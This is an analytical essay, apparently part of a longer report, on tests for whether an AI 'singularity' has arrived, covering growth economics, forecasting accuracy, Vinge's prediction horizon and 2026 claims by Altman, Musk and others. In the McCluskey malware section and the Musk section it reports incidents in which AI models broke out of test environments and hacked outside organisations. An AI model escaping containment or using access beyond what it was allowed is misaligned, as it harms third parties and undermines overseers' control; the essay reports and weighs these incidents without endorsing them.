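A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each assumption had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold 33% of the time. But they are not independent, because an AI that could automate research would also make fast automation much more likely. The fifth assumption may also not be strictly necessary. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth explodes after 70 years with technology improving at a steady 10% a year, so automated research may mainly affect when the explosion happens. How much automated research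 could speed itself up depends on the returns to research.

The second assumption seems the most doubtful. As automated goods get cheaper, people may spend more on things that machines can't supply, such as land, live performances and care from another person. Those things then make up a larger share of the economy and slow its growth. In his demand-side test, Nordhaus found a weak version of this pattern in more than 80 years of American spending. *Past Automation and Future AI: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about production. Human review was such a weak link in software production.

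History gives some support to both sides. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, and ask why growth stayed so steady through most of the twentieth century despite that automation. One answer is weak links. On the other hand, an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti finds that machines' productivity at each task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Productivity at a task therefore grows faster once machines take it over, and AI could shift many tasks to machines at once.

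Weak demand is a separate worry from scarce inputs. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who lose their wages to automation are the same people who buy the products. The usual reply is that the income workers lose goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend or invest it. That reply fails if the owners want to save more than firms want to invest, which is why Moll and Imas list demand and investment together. Imas still thinks a collapse is unlikely and discussed the reasons in an interview with Patel.

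Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) argues more broadly that nearly all economic studies of AI examine how much more we could produce, and hardly any examine what the extra output would be for. Growth comes from meeting people's needs and wants, so a forecast that leaves them out is incomplete.

Economists and AI developers have argued about this for years without agreeing. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they differ less in their views on AI than in their prior beliefs, such as how readily the world changes.

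### Quiggin's knife-edge

In October 2026, Quiggin noticed that he had already worked out an answer to the question Moll and Imas were discussing, in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

The argument, which appears in full in his original *Singularity draft review* (2005), turns on how much more computing people buy when the price falls. If the price is P and the elasticity of demand is ε, the quantity people buy is proportional to P^(−ε), so their total spending is proportional to P^(1−ε). Suppose the price of computing falls a thousandfold:

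| Elasticity of demand | Spending on computing afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 times |
| 1.0 | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 4 times |

With an elasticity below 1, computing becomes almost free, its share of the economy shrinks, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. With an elasticity above 1, computing's share keeps rising and raises total growth. A sector that grows by 50% a year adds one percentage point to national growth if it makes up 2% of the economy, and ten if it makes up 20%. Only an elasticity very close to 1 produces the steady growth of recent decades, and Quiggin calls this a knife-edge. He suggested that the economy might stay on it if many problems turn out to be like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power.

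In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near but did not rule out unprecedented growth. His view in late November 2026 is similar. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, expects AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others unchanged. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible at present because spending on AI seems to be levelling off, but says no one can tell for sure.

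A levelling off in spending is weaker evidence than it sounds. If prices are falling fast and spending is flat, people must be buying much more, and the elasticity is about 1. That would put the economy at or near the boundary between the two cases.

The bigger difficulty is that the elasticity depends on what computers can do. Demand for computers that only calculate levels off once everyone has enough calculation, but it grows again each time computers become able to do another kind of work, such as running a laboratory or caring for the sick. Decades of data on calculating machines therefore can't settle how people would respond to machines with these broader abilities. A test could still use Quiggin's argument by tracking whether AI's share of total spending keeps rising as its price falls.

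### Booms, free goods and late figures

Growth can be high for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Irish GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there. Guyana's rose by more than 60% in 2022 because of oil. In the third quarter of 2020, American output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% as businesses reopened after the first pandemic closures. All three would have passed Nordhaus's 20% threshold. A usable test would have to cover the world, or at least a large economy, and require the growth to last for several years.

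Spending on AI can itself produce a boom. Furman estimates that data centres and the stock market together have raised American GDP by about 0.6%, excluding any gains in productivity. The spending would raise GDP in much the same way even if the data centres turned out to be useless. If share prices fell and construction stopped, his model implies roughly the opposite effect on GDP.

Even lasting growth of 15% would not show that machines had surpassed people, because large numbers of cheap, competent systems could produce it. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, AI does less than half of today's cognitive work. Such growth would be a false positive by Vinge's definition, but anyone who defines the singularity by the break in growth, as Nordhaus does, could accept it as the singularity.

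GDP can also understate how much has changed. It leaves out unpaid housework, and it can fall when a free service replaces a paid one. If a free AI system gives someone the advice they would have bought from a doctor for $200, GDP falls by $200 even though the patient is no worse off. Most of what matters about a singularity might not appear in GDP for a while, particularly if a superhuman system spent its first year on mathematics or planning.

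Growth of 30% would be obvious in the first year, but smaller breaks take a long time to confirm because American growth varies by about two percentage points from year to year. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about four years of data to establish that the average had risen from 2% to 4%, and about 64 years for a rise of half a point.

Official statistics would be too slow to track growth at Hanson's pace. The American government publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends. If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow about 90-fold during the quarter and more than quadruple again before the estimate was published.

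## A future that can no longer be predicted

Another proposed test defines the singularity as the point beyond which people's forecasts fail. The comparison is with a black hole, where no light escapes from inside the event horizon, so nobody outside can see in. The black hole's own singularity is at its centre, where the equations of general relativity stop giving sensible answers.

Vernor Vinge wrote in 1998 that his meaning of "singularity" included a "prediction horizon" as well as the mathematical idea of a place where a simple model fails. But a black hole's horizon and its singularity are in different places, and they suggest different experiences. People might cross an event horizon without noticing anything, whereas they should notice if they were approaching a wall that they couldn't see past.

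### The opaque wall

Vinge thought science-fiction writers ran into the problem first, because some of them try to work out in detail what technology may do. They could once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead. By 1993, according to Vinge, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and careful extrapolation led them to something unknowable quite soon. Even empires of a few planets now seemed to belong to a post-human age, as galactic empires once had.

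In his 2010 talk, Vinge said people had not learned any more about what the world would be like after the singularity, because the most intelligent beings in it would be beyond us, as they were not after the invention of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. He thought people might have learned something about the run-up to the singularity, which he called "a more tractable question".

This distinction makes the criterion awkward to use. Forecasts of next year's AI systems could stay accurate right up to the singularity, because they concern only the period before it. The forecasts that should fail are those about the world afterwards, and nobody can check those until the singularity has happened.

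Vinge also made the claim in a strong and a mild form. His intuition favoured the strong form, that a superhuman world would be unknowable to us. He found it easier to defend the mild form, that progress in such a world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Progress could easily become less understandable and still be predictable. A participant in a 1998 debate on Vinge's idea remarked that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, but airlines can still predict when its flights will leave and arrive.

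### Stock markets and weather

Nick Szabo objected in 2011 that unpredictability is nothing new. He wrote that by this definition the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. He made the same point about social changes that few people foresaw, such as the sexual revolution.

Gwern replied that we can predict a great deal about both of Szabo's examples. Nobody knows what a share will cost next Tuesday, but statistical models describe the market's long-term return and how often it swings sharply. Scientists disagree about whether the climate will warm by zero or five degrees, but none suggests a vastly larger rise. After Vinge's singularity, by contrast, we could not say whether there would be any humans or whether economic growth would explode. Life might even go on much as before, with only modest changes such as better phones. Gwern thought the best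 guess would be to treat the possibilities as equally likely, as people do when they have no model.

Under this reply, forecasts have failed when they do no better than an even spread of probability, which gives the criterion a threshold it had lacked. But an even spread depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If the options are that humans survive or die out, each gets 50%. If we add a third option, that they merge with machines, survival in the ordinary sense drops to 33%, even though we have no new evidence.

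The ignorance Gwern describes may also be too complete. In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would still rule out some futures. Even a dominant AI could probably not send signals faster than light, and there are computing problems it could not solve efficiently. Such limits leave open most of what people want to know, such as whether they will have jobs or be alive, but they show that some predictions would still hold.

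### What goldfish and insects know

Nielsen was taking part in the most organised attempt to examine Vinge's claim. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody stayed on one topic long enough to criticise it well. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list. Vinge noticed that these critics objected most often to his claim that the future after the singularity is unknowable, whereas people usually doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human.

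Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and have general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds very different from their own. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead, with no sharp horizon beyond which prediction fails. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking about the subject.

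Economics and natural selection might still apply after the singularity. If many superhuman minds compete for limited resources, the ones that are better at getting resources and copying themselves will become more common. We can predict this without knowing what they think. But if a single machine took control of everything, there would be no competition, and we could infer little from natural selection about what the machine would do.

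Finney (1998) made a similar argument about insects. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but its instinct to fly away from large animals works on people too. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do well around people. Insects' instincts are in effect a rough model of us that is right about the few things it covers. In the same way, we might be able to predict some simple things about superhuman minds.

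Insects can predict humans only to a limited extent, though. A cockroach instinctively runs from a foot, but it can't foresee a fumigation scheduled for later in the week. It can't predict the human plans that matter most to it, and our position might be similar.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson. He had come to think it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's, but supported by extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson was still disappointed, and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans.

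The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also took part, raised a practical objection to the strong claim. If people could know nothing about what follows a singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't tell which actions would help. Anyone who works on making superhuman AI safe therefore assumes that at least some predictions will hold.

### A horizon that moves

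In a July 1998 email, Hanson pointed out that predictions get harder the further ahead people look, whatever today's date is. A singularity requires something much stronger, a special date beyond which prediction fails.

Suppose nothing after 2040 can be predicted. In 2030 a five-year forecast could still be good, but by 2039 a two-year forecast would be worthless. How far ahead we can forecast would shrink as 2040 approached, whereas under ordinary uncertainty it stays the same as time passes.

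Michael Lorrey, another participant in the email debate, thought the limit of what people can predict would keep moving further into the future. If technology makes people more intelligent as they approach the singularity, they will be able to predict further ahead. They will still think of themselves as human, and the events they cannot comprehend will still lie in the future. On this view the singularity never arrives, so no test could detect it.

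Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon rather than a singularity. But he expected the change to be as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. He compared it to an embryo growing into a child, which we wouldn't normally call an improved embryo, so those who could predict what follows the singularity might no longer be us in any useful sense.

Whether the future is predictable depends on who is predicting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. If machines kept making accurate forecasts after people had lost the ability, anyone who trusted the machines could still plan ahead, as most of us already do with weather forecasts. A measure of forecasting accuracy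 that included the machines could then miss a singularity as Vinge defined it.

### How wrong forecasts have been

Hanson's distinction suggests a way to test whether the future is becoming harder to predict. Forecasters could be asked the same kind of question every year, always the same distance ahead, to see whether their answers become less accurate. Nobody has a long enough record to do this properly, but recent forecasting contests offer some evidence.

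The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks predictions that 169 superforecasters and experts made in 2022. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the AI progress that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
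| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84. By gwern's standard, both groups did far worse than people with no model.

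One surprising result isn't enough to show that a group's forecasts have failed, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they may share one cause, since AI was improving faster than people expected.

The tournament's forecasters were also badly wrong about carbon capture, where nobody thinks a singularity has occurred, so their errors probably don't show that a singularity has made the future unpredictable. In this case they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

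Individual forecasters also did no better, across all the questions, than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. This was partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Still, a future that anyone can predict by extending a trend is not unknowable. Some of the forecasters' errors came from underestimating a trend that was already visible.

Forecasters also seem to learn. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress in an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. The AI experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

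Predictions for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the middle forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

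These forecasters looked about one year ahead, while those in the 2022 tournament looked up to three years ahead, so we can't tell whether forecasting has become easier or harder. But the results give no sign that forecasting a year ahead was impossible in 2025.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had come in under three weeks, although a single new model can cause a jump that is a poor guide to the next one.

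All these questions concern the period before the singularity, when Vinge thought prediction was possible, so we may learn little from them about forecasts of what comes after. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that nobody can build a track record on the arrival of AGI, only on smaller questions that get answered sooner. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. We therefore can't judge whose long-term forecasts to trust by checking who was right about benchmarks.

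Experts still make long-range forecasts. In the 2026 survey, they gave AI an average 11% chance of having an impact by 2040 comparable to the rise of humans, the event Vinge long considered the closest parallel to the singularity. If AGI comes before 2100, their median estimate for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 26 years between those last two dates show that the experts are very uncertain, but they are far from having no view.

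### Smoke without an alarm

Even if there were signs, people might not act on them. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He was answering people who thought work on AI safety could wait until AGI was clearly close.

His argument begins with an experiment from 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody did anything, even when the smoke made them cough.

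If students in groups had behaved as they did alone, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone responded in only three groups in eight. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and sees only people who look calm.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky thought there would be plenty of signs of AGI, but that, as with smoke, people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

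The first impressive tasks machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. People can explain away each new success by saying the task was easier than it seemed, and they are often partly right.

Experts have also failed to foresee developments in their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky picked these striking cases to make his point, so they don't show how often experts are wrong in this way. They do show that experts can feel just as unable to see how to do something two years before they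 succeed as they would fifty years before.

A reader of the essay explained this with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If AGI depends on insights that arrive unpredictably, sensible forecasters' estimates could likewise give no warning that it is close. Real progress is less random than a die because researchers can watch benchmark scores rise, but those scores don't show when AGI will arrive if nobody knows how many insights are still missing.

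Katja Grace, an AI researcher who has run large surveys of AI experts, replied in 2021 that a fire alarm is the wrong way to think about the public discussion of AGI, because people deal with many dangers without one, as evidence builds up and they argue about it. Later events partly support her. In 2023 the leaders of several AI companies signed a public statement on the risks of AI, though no single event had made it clear to everyone that AGI was near. Once enough respected people say they are worried, others can say so without embarrassment. Yudkowsky could still answer that removing the embarrassment did not settle the argument about when AGI will arrive.

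Also in 2021, Peter McCluskey, an investor who had commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, described ways in which people might notice or miss the approach of human-level AI. He counted as an alarm anything that left 90% of AI researchers more worried than a moderately worried author of the time. He admitted that his probabilities were guesses:

- A company spends something like $100 billion on computing in a year. He gave a 20% chance that this would be a valid alarm and 10% that it would be a false one.
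- AI passes humans in one field after another, at a pace that is hard to measure, and people can't agree whether to worry (15%). McCluskey compared this to the years after 1903, when many authorities doubted reports that the Wrights had flown.
- Malicious software that rewrites itself does serious damage. He gave a 10% chance that this would raise the alarm about AI, and 60% that damage would occur without people focusing on AI.
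- A model passes a strict Turing test but isn't capable of anything dangerous, and people take this as proof that AI is safe (5%).

In the last scenario, the judges are skilled and are offered a large reward for judging correctly. Alternatively, the model applies for remote jobs at technology companies and gets them as often as people do, but rarely keeps one for more than a few weeks. Policymakers who had heard great claims for the model conclude that humans have abilities no software can match. A test meant as a warning would have the opposite effect. The five-minute tests that models have passed in recent years were much easier than this, so McCluskey's scenario hasn't happened, but people could reason the same way after any overhyped test.

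The malware scenario looks closer. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken out of a test environment and hacked several outside organisations, shortly after a similar incident with an OpenAI model. Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that the OpenAI case showed incompetent security and had nothing to do with superintelligence. He may well be right, but this is also the kind of dispute over an ambiguous warning sign that Yudkowsky expected.

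### Crossing without noticing

The comparison with black holes also suggests that nobody would notice the singularity when it arrived. Bostrom made this point in 2026, when executives were announcing the singularity. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he says that people falling into a black hole cross the event horizon and are cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, but to them "everything still seems the same as before".

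In Bostrom's version, the important moment is when people lose the ability to turn back, which is different from when their forecasts fail. A society could pass that point while it could still forecast the next year well, or lose the ability to forecast while it could still switch the machines off. His version may describe the greater danger, but it is useless as a test because, by his own account, the people involved can't tell when it happens.

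Anil Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat. The feeling of being at a turning point is therefore not evidence that the singularity has arrived.

The arithmetic supports him. If some ability doubles every year, it will gain 32 times as much in the next five years as it did in the last five. This ratio was the same ten years ago and will be the same ten years from now, as long as the doubling continues.

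Seth's argument applies only to exponential growth. In hyperbolic growth the doubling times shrink, so someone who measured them carefully could in principle tell the two apart before the singularity, even though living through either would feel much the same.

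## The statements of 2026 that the singularity has arrived

A year before Seth spoke, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the same curve in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and concluded that people could be living through the singularity and find it "impressive but manageable". Seth draws the opposite conclusion from the curve, that we should distrust the feeling of being at a turning point.

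### Altman's smooth curve

Altman's essay began "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but it described a slow change. He wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit", as people get used to each new wonder and start to expect the next. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He called the help that AI gives AI researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning an early form of the loop in which AI builds better AI.

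Altman did not define the singularity. His account is closest to Kurzweil's period of rapid change, but he described progress as "one smooth curve", and no point on such a curve is special enough to be a horizon. The curve can have a horizon only if the horizon is where people lose the ability to turn back, as in Bostrom's comparison, because losing that ability need not affect the rate of progress. Altman gave no evidence that people had lost this ability. His closing advice, to align AI with what people want and then share access to it widely, assumes that they still have it.

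He did say that if AI let people do a decade's research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". He didn't offer this as a test, but we can use the lower figure, a tenfold speed-up, as a rough threshold. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Altman's forecasts have been more accurate. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, and they have arrived. He also thought robots that do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. He got the outline of 2026 right a year ahead, which supports the claim that progress is fast but counts slightly against any definition of the singularity based on unpredictability.

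On 25 July 2026 Altman made a stronger claim on the podcast *Relentless*: "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added, "This is the moment." In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports Altman's recollection that ten years earlier he and his colleagues discussed superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it. That shows how much his expectations had changed, but not that machines had surpassed people. The word "moment" also fits poorly with a singularity that happens gradually. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that on Altman's gradual version, people could treat each new capability as a sign that the transformation has arrived. No evidence would count against that version unless it stated a threshold.

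Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, offered firmer grounds in The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026). He said the singularity might have been reached, because AI models can solve mathematical problems that people can't.

### Hassabis's foothills

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made a milder claim in May 2026, when he told a company conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". According to Hoque's *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Hassabis said people would realise this when they looked back, and predicts AGI by 2029 or 2030.

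Hassabis said the singularity was approaching, so signs such as wider automation and new scientific results are the right kind of evidence for his claim. They are weak evidence, though, because they could appear even if no singularity were coming. His date for AGI is a more useful test. If 2030 passes without AGI, either the singularity was not approaching or it was further away than he thought.

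### Musk's posts

Elon Musk has made the claim more often than anyone. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he had been making it since January. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, traces it back to 2017 and, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, accuses Sam Altman of copying Musk.

In July 2026, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances, which mentioned that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. In another post that summer he gave a more general reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things."

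That reason is true, but machines have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, and adding more tasks to the list doesn't show when a singularity begins. Seth told Live Science that being really good at even many things "is not being in the singularity". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models in the OpenAI incident were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

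On 22 November, after news of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026), from the Dutch news blog GeenStijl, reproduces the post. Musk reportedly wrote much the same that day about Tesla's V15 driving software. On 28 November he answered "Yes" when the maker of a video about solved mathematical problems asked whether the singularity had come.

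Musk said people were in the singularity months before he announced that superintelligence had arrived. This order is odd under Vinge's definition, in which superhuman intelligence sets off the singularity. Musk could answer that the singularity is a long period that starts before superintelligence does. In that case, the November proof was not the evidence that the singularity had begun.

Musk's test for superintelligence is at least clear. EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* reports him as saying that proving the Riemann hypothesis is beyond current human ability and would meet his definition of superintelligence. If he said this before the proof appeared, it was a prediction that could have failed; otherwise, he may have fitted the definition to the result. The article came out in December but wrongly treats the problem as unsolved, so it doesn't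 show which came first.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, and many later theorems assume it is true. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and announced the result on 20 November 2026. ifeng's *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, confirmed the proof the next day. The Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau said the proof had brought mathematics into a new era.

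The AI-assisted proof meets Musk's definition of superintelligence, and it strengthens Romano's case, since mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 167 years. But it doesn't show that a machine can surpass people at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires. In the same month, Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's ordinary research work, and none met the standard for an employee on any task.

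Alpöge also contributed to the result. He wrote that he had guided Claude through the proof, but that it then "began to leave me in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). His role weakens the claim that a machine alone has surpassed us. It is less of a problem for Vinge, because one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence is a very close link between people and computers. Together, Alpöge and Claude did what no mathematician had done alone, which makes the pair superhuman in one field but still far from meeting Vinge's stronger standard.

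Mathematics may also be a favourable case for AI. A program such as Lean can check proofs, so an AI system can try a huge number of approaches and find out which ones work without waiting for a person to judge them. Historians and managers have nothing like this, and a biologist may have to wait months for an experiment. An AI system's breakthrough in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of its ability in other fields than the same breakthrough by a human mathematician would be of that person's ability.

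Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, partly answers this by listing other results from the same week in November. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart, a Stanford physicist posted a proposal on quantum gravity after months of work with GPT-6 Astra, and a historian used the same model to name, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. The sketchbook may be the most relevant to the question of breadth, because no program can check who drew a picture. In both the physics and the history, however, a person chose the problem and used the model.

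### Counting solved problems

The video that Musk endorsed on 28 November comes closer to measuring a discontinuity. According to RT en Español's *Elon Musk coincide* (2026), it counts 333 mathematical problems solved since 1880, 149 of them in 2026. The other 184 were solved over the previous 146 years, about 1.3 a year, so the rate in 2026 was more than a hundred times the earlier average.

If the count is fair, this is a real break in the rate of change, which meets the condition in Vinge's 2005 explanation of the word. But the result depends on which problems are on the list. Mathematicians solve thousands of problems every year, and one that AI solved in 2026 may be more likely to be noticed and listed than one that a person solved in 1974. The average since 1880 is also a poor baseline, because a comparison with 2024 and 2025 would show much more about how sudden the change was.

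Even a fair count of solved problems could jump because a new method can solve part of an old backlog. Suppose mathematicians have 1,000 well-known open problems and a new AI system can solve 15% of them. It solves 150 in its first year, and after that only whatever new problems it is able to solve. The count would look like the start of a singularity for one year and then collapse. To keep solving 150 a year, AI would have to keep improving enough to solve harder problems, and one year's count can't show whether it will.

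### A proof that people have not yet understood

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a different conclusion from the Riemann proof. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on 22 November. He argued that nearly every field could soon advance faster than people can understand or monitor, just as mathematicians had not yet fully understood this proof. He relies on Vinge's mild claim that progress will become harder to understand, and the proof fits that claim in one field. It has 17 million lines of code, which mathematicians still have to turn into an argument that people can follow.

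But people can use a result without following every step. Mathematicians have relied on a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem since 1976, and no singularity followed. They also know exactly what the new proof establishes. As Musk himself noted, its practical value is that theorems that depended on the Riemann hypothesis no longer need to assume it. A world in which experts understood neither how their machines worked nor what the results meant would be much closer to Vinge's singularity.

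### The Sydney objections

Most of the published criticism dates from the summer, before the Riemann proof. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, base their definition on Vinge. They look for AI that repeatedly improves itself and for machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, and they find neither.

Riemer and Peter object to the second feature because they think the intelligence of people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. AI is better than nearly all of us at drafting a contract but very bad at some things any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". If they are right, Altman's claim is confused, but then they can't also argue that it is false because AI has not exceeded us.

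We can still compare AI with people without a single scale, however. A machine that beat people at every intellectual task would be ahead on any scale we chose, and both Good's definition and Vinge's stronger one require this. AI doesn't meet that standard, because it fails at some tasks a child can do. The Riemann proof adds to the list of things AI can do better than people, or at least help them do better, but it doesn't remove those failures.

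On self-improvement, their point about fixed weights resembles one Bostrom made to Business Insider. The Week reports that he compared using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Since Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, this objection is weaker evidence of a limit on what AI can achieve, but it still describes well what such systems lack.

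Riemer and Peter's stronger point, that people still start each round of improvement, still holds. Der Spiegel (2026) describes a useful test of this, in which a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. Today's models can't do this, and people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. The article adds that AI is not good enough at judging its own results. Lean weakens that objection in mathematics, but people still mostly choose what to work on.

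METR's autumn assessment is evidence against the claim that AI contributes little to its own development. But "recursive self-improvement", like "singularity", has loose and strict meanings. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, uses it for AI systems that help train their successors, which already happens. Axios reserves the term for AI that repeatedly builds more powerful successors with minimal human guidance, and reported in August that the industry had not achieved this. The announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be true in the loose sense but false in the strict one.

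### One test and two verdicts

Agreeing on a test does not necessarily settle whether the singularity has arrived. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts agreed on how to test Altman's claim but disagreed on whether it passed.

In his essay, Hoque tests Altman's claim with two questions: whether AI is reaching or surpassing human capabilities, and whether the self-reinforcing cycle has begun. He answers that machines have surpassed people only in some narrow fields, and that a feedback loop is forming but people still direct it. Someone else could accept all his facts and answer yes to both questions, because AI has surpassed some human capabilities and Google DeepMind has used its Gemini models to find better algorithms for training Gemini. The two would disagree about how much is enough, which Hoque's questions don't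 specify.

### Marcus and the ten tasks

Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the singularity. He therefore tries several definitions and finds that none fits:

- Growth beyond human control. He says people can still switch the systems off.
- Kurzweil's merger of people and machines. Hoque notes that Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, had enrolled only 21 people in its trials by January 2026.
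- A future we can't see into. He doesn't think we have reached that point.
- Good's machine that far surpasses every person. Marcus calls the idea that we have built one "laughable".

This is fairer than choosing one definition and rejecting the claim on that basis. The Riemann proof does not answer the first two objections, but the control objection does not apply to every definition. Good hoped the ultraintelligent machine would be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so a machine that people could switch off might still meet his definition. The same reply applies to Jackson, who also wants to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself.

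Marcus also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. That is evidence against rapid automation, but only weak evidence about whether the singularity has arrived, because in one of Nordhaus's simulations growth explodes while everyone keeps their job.

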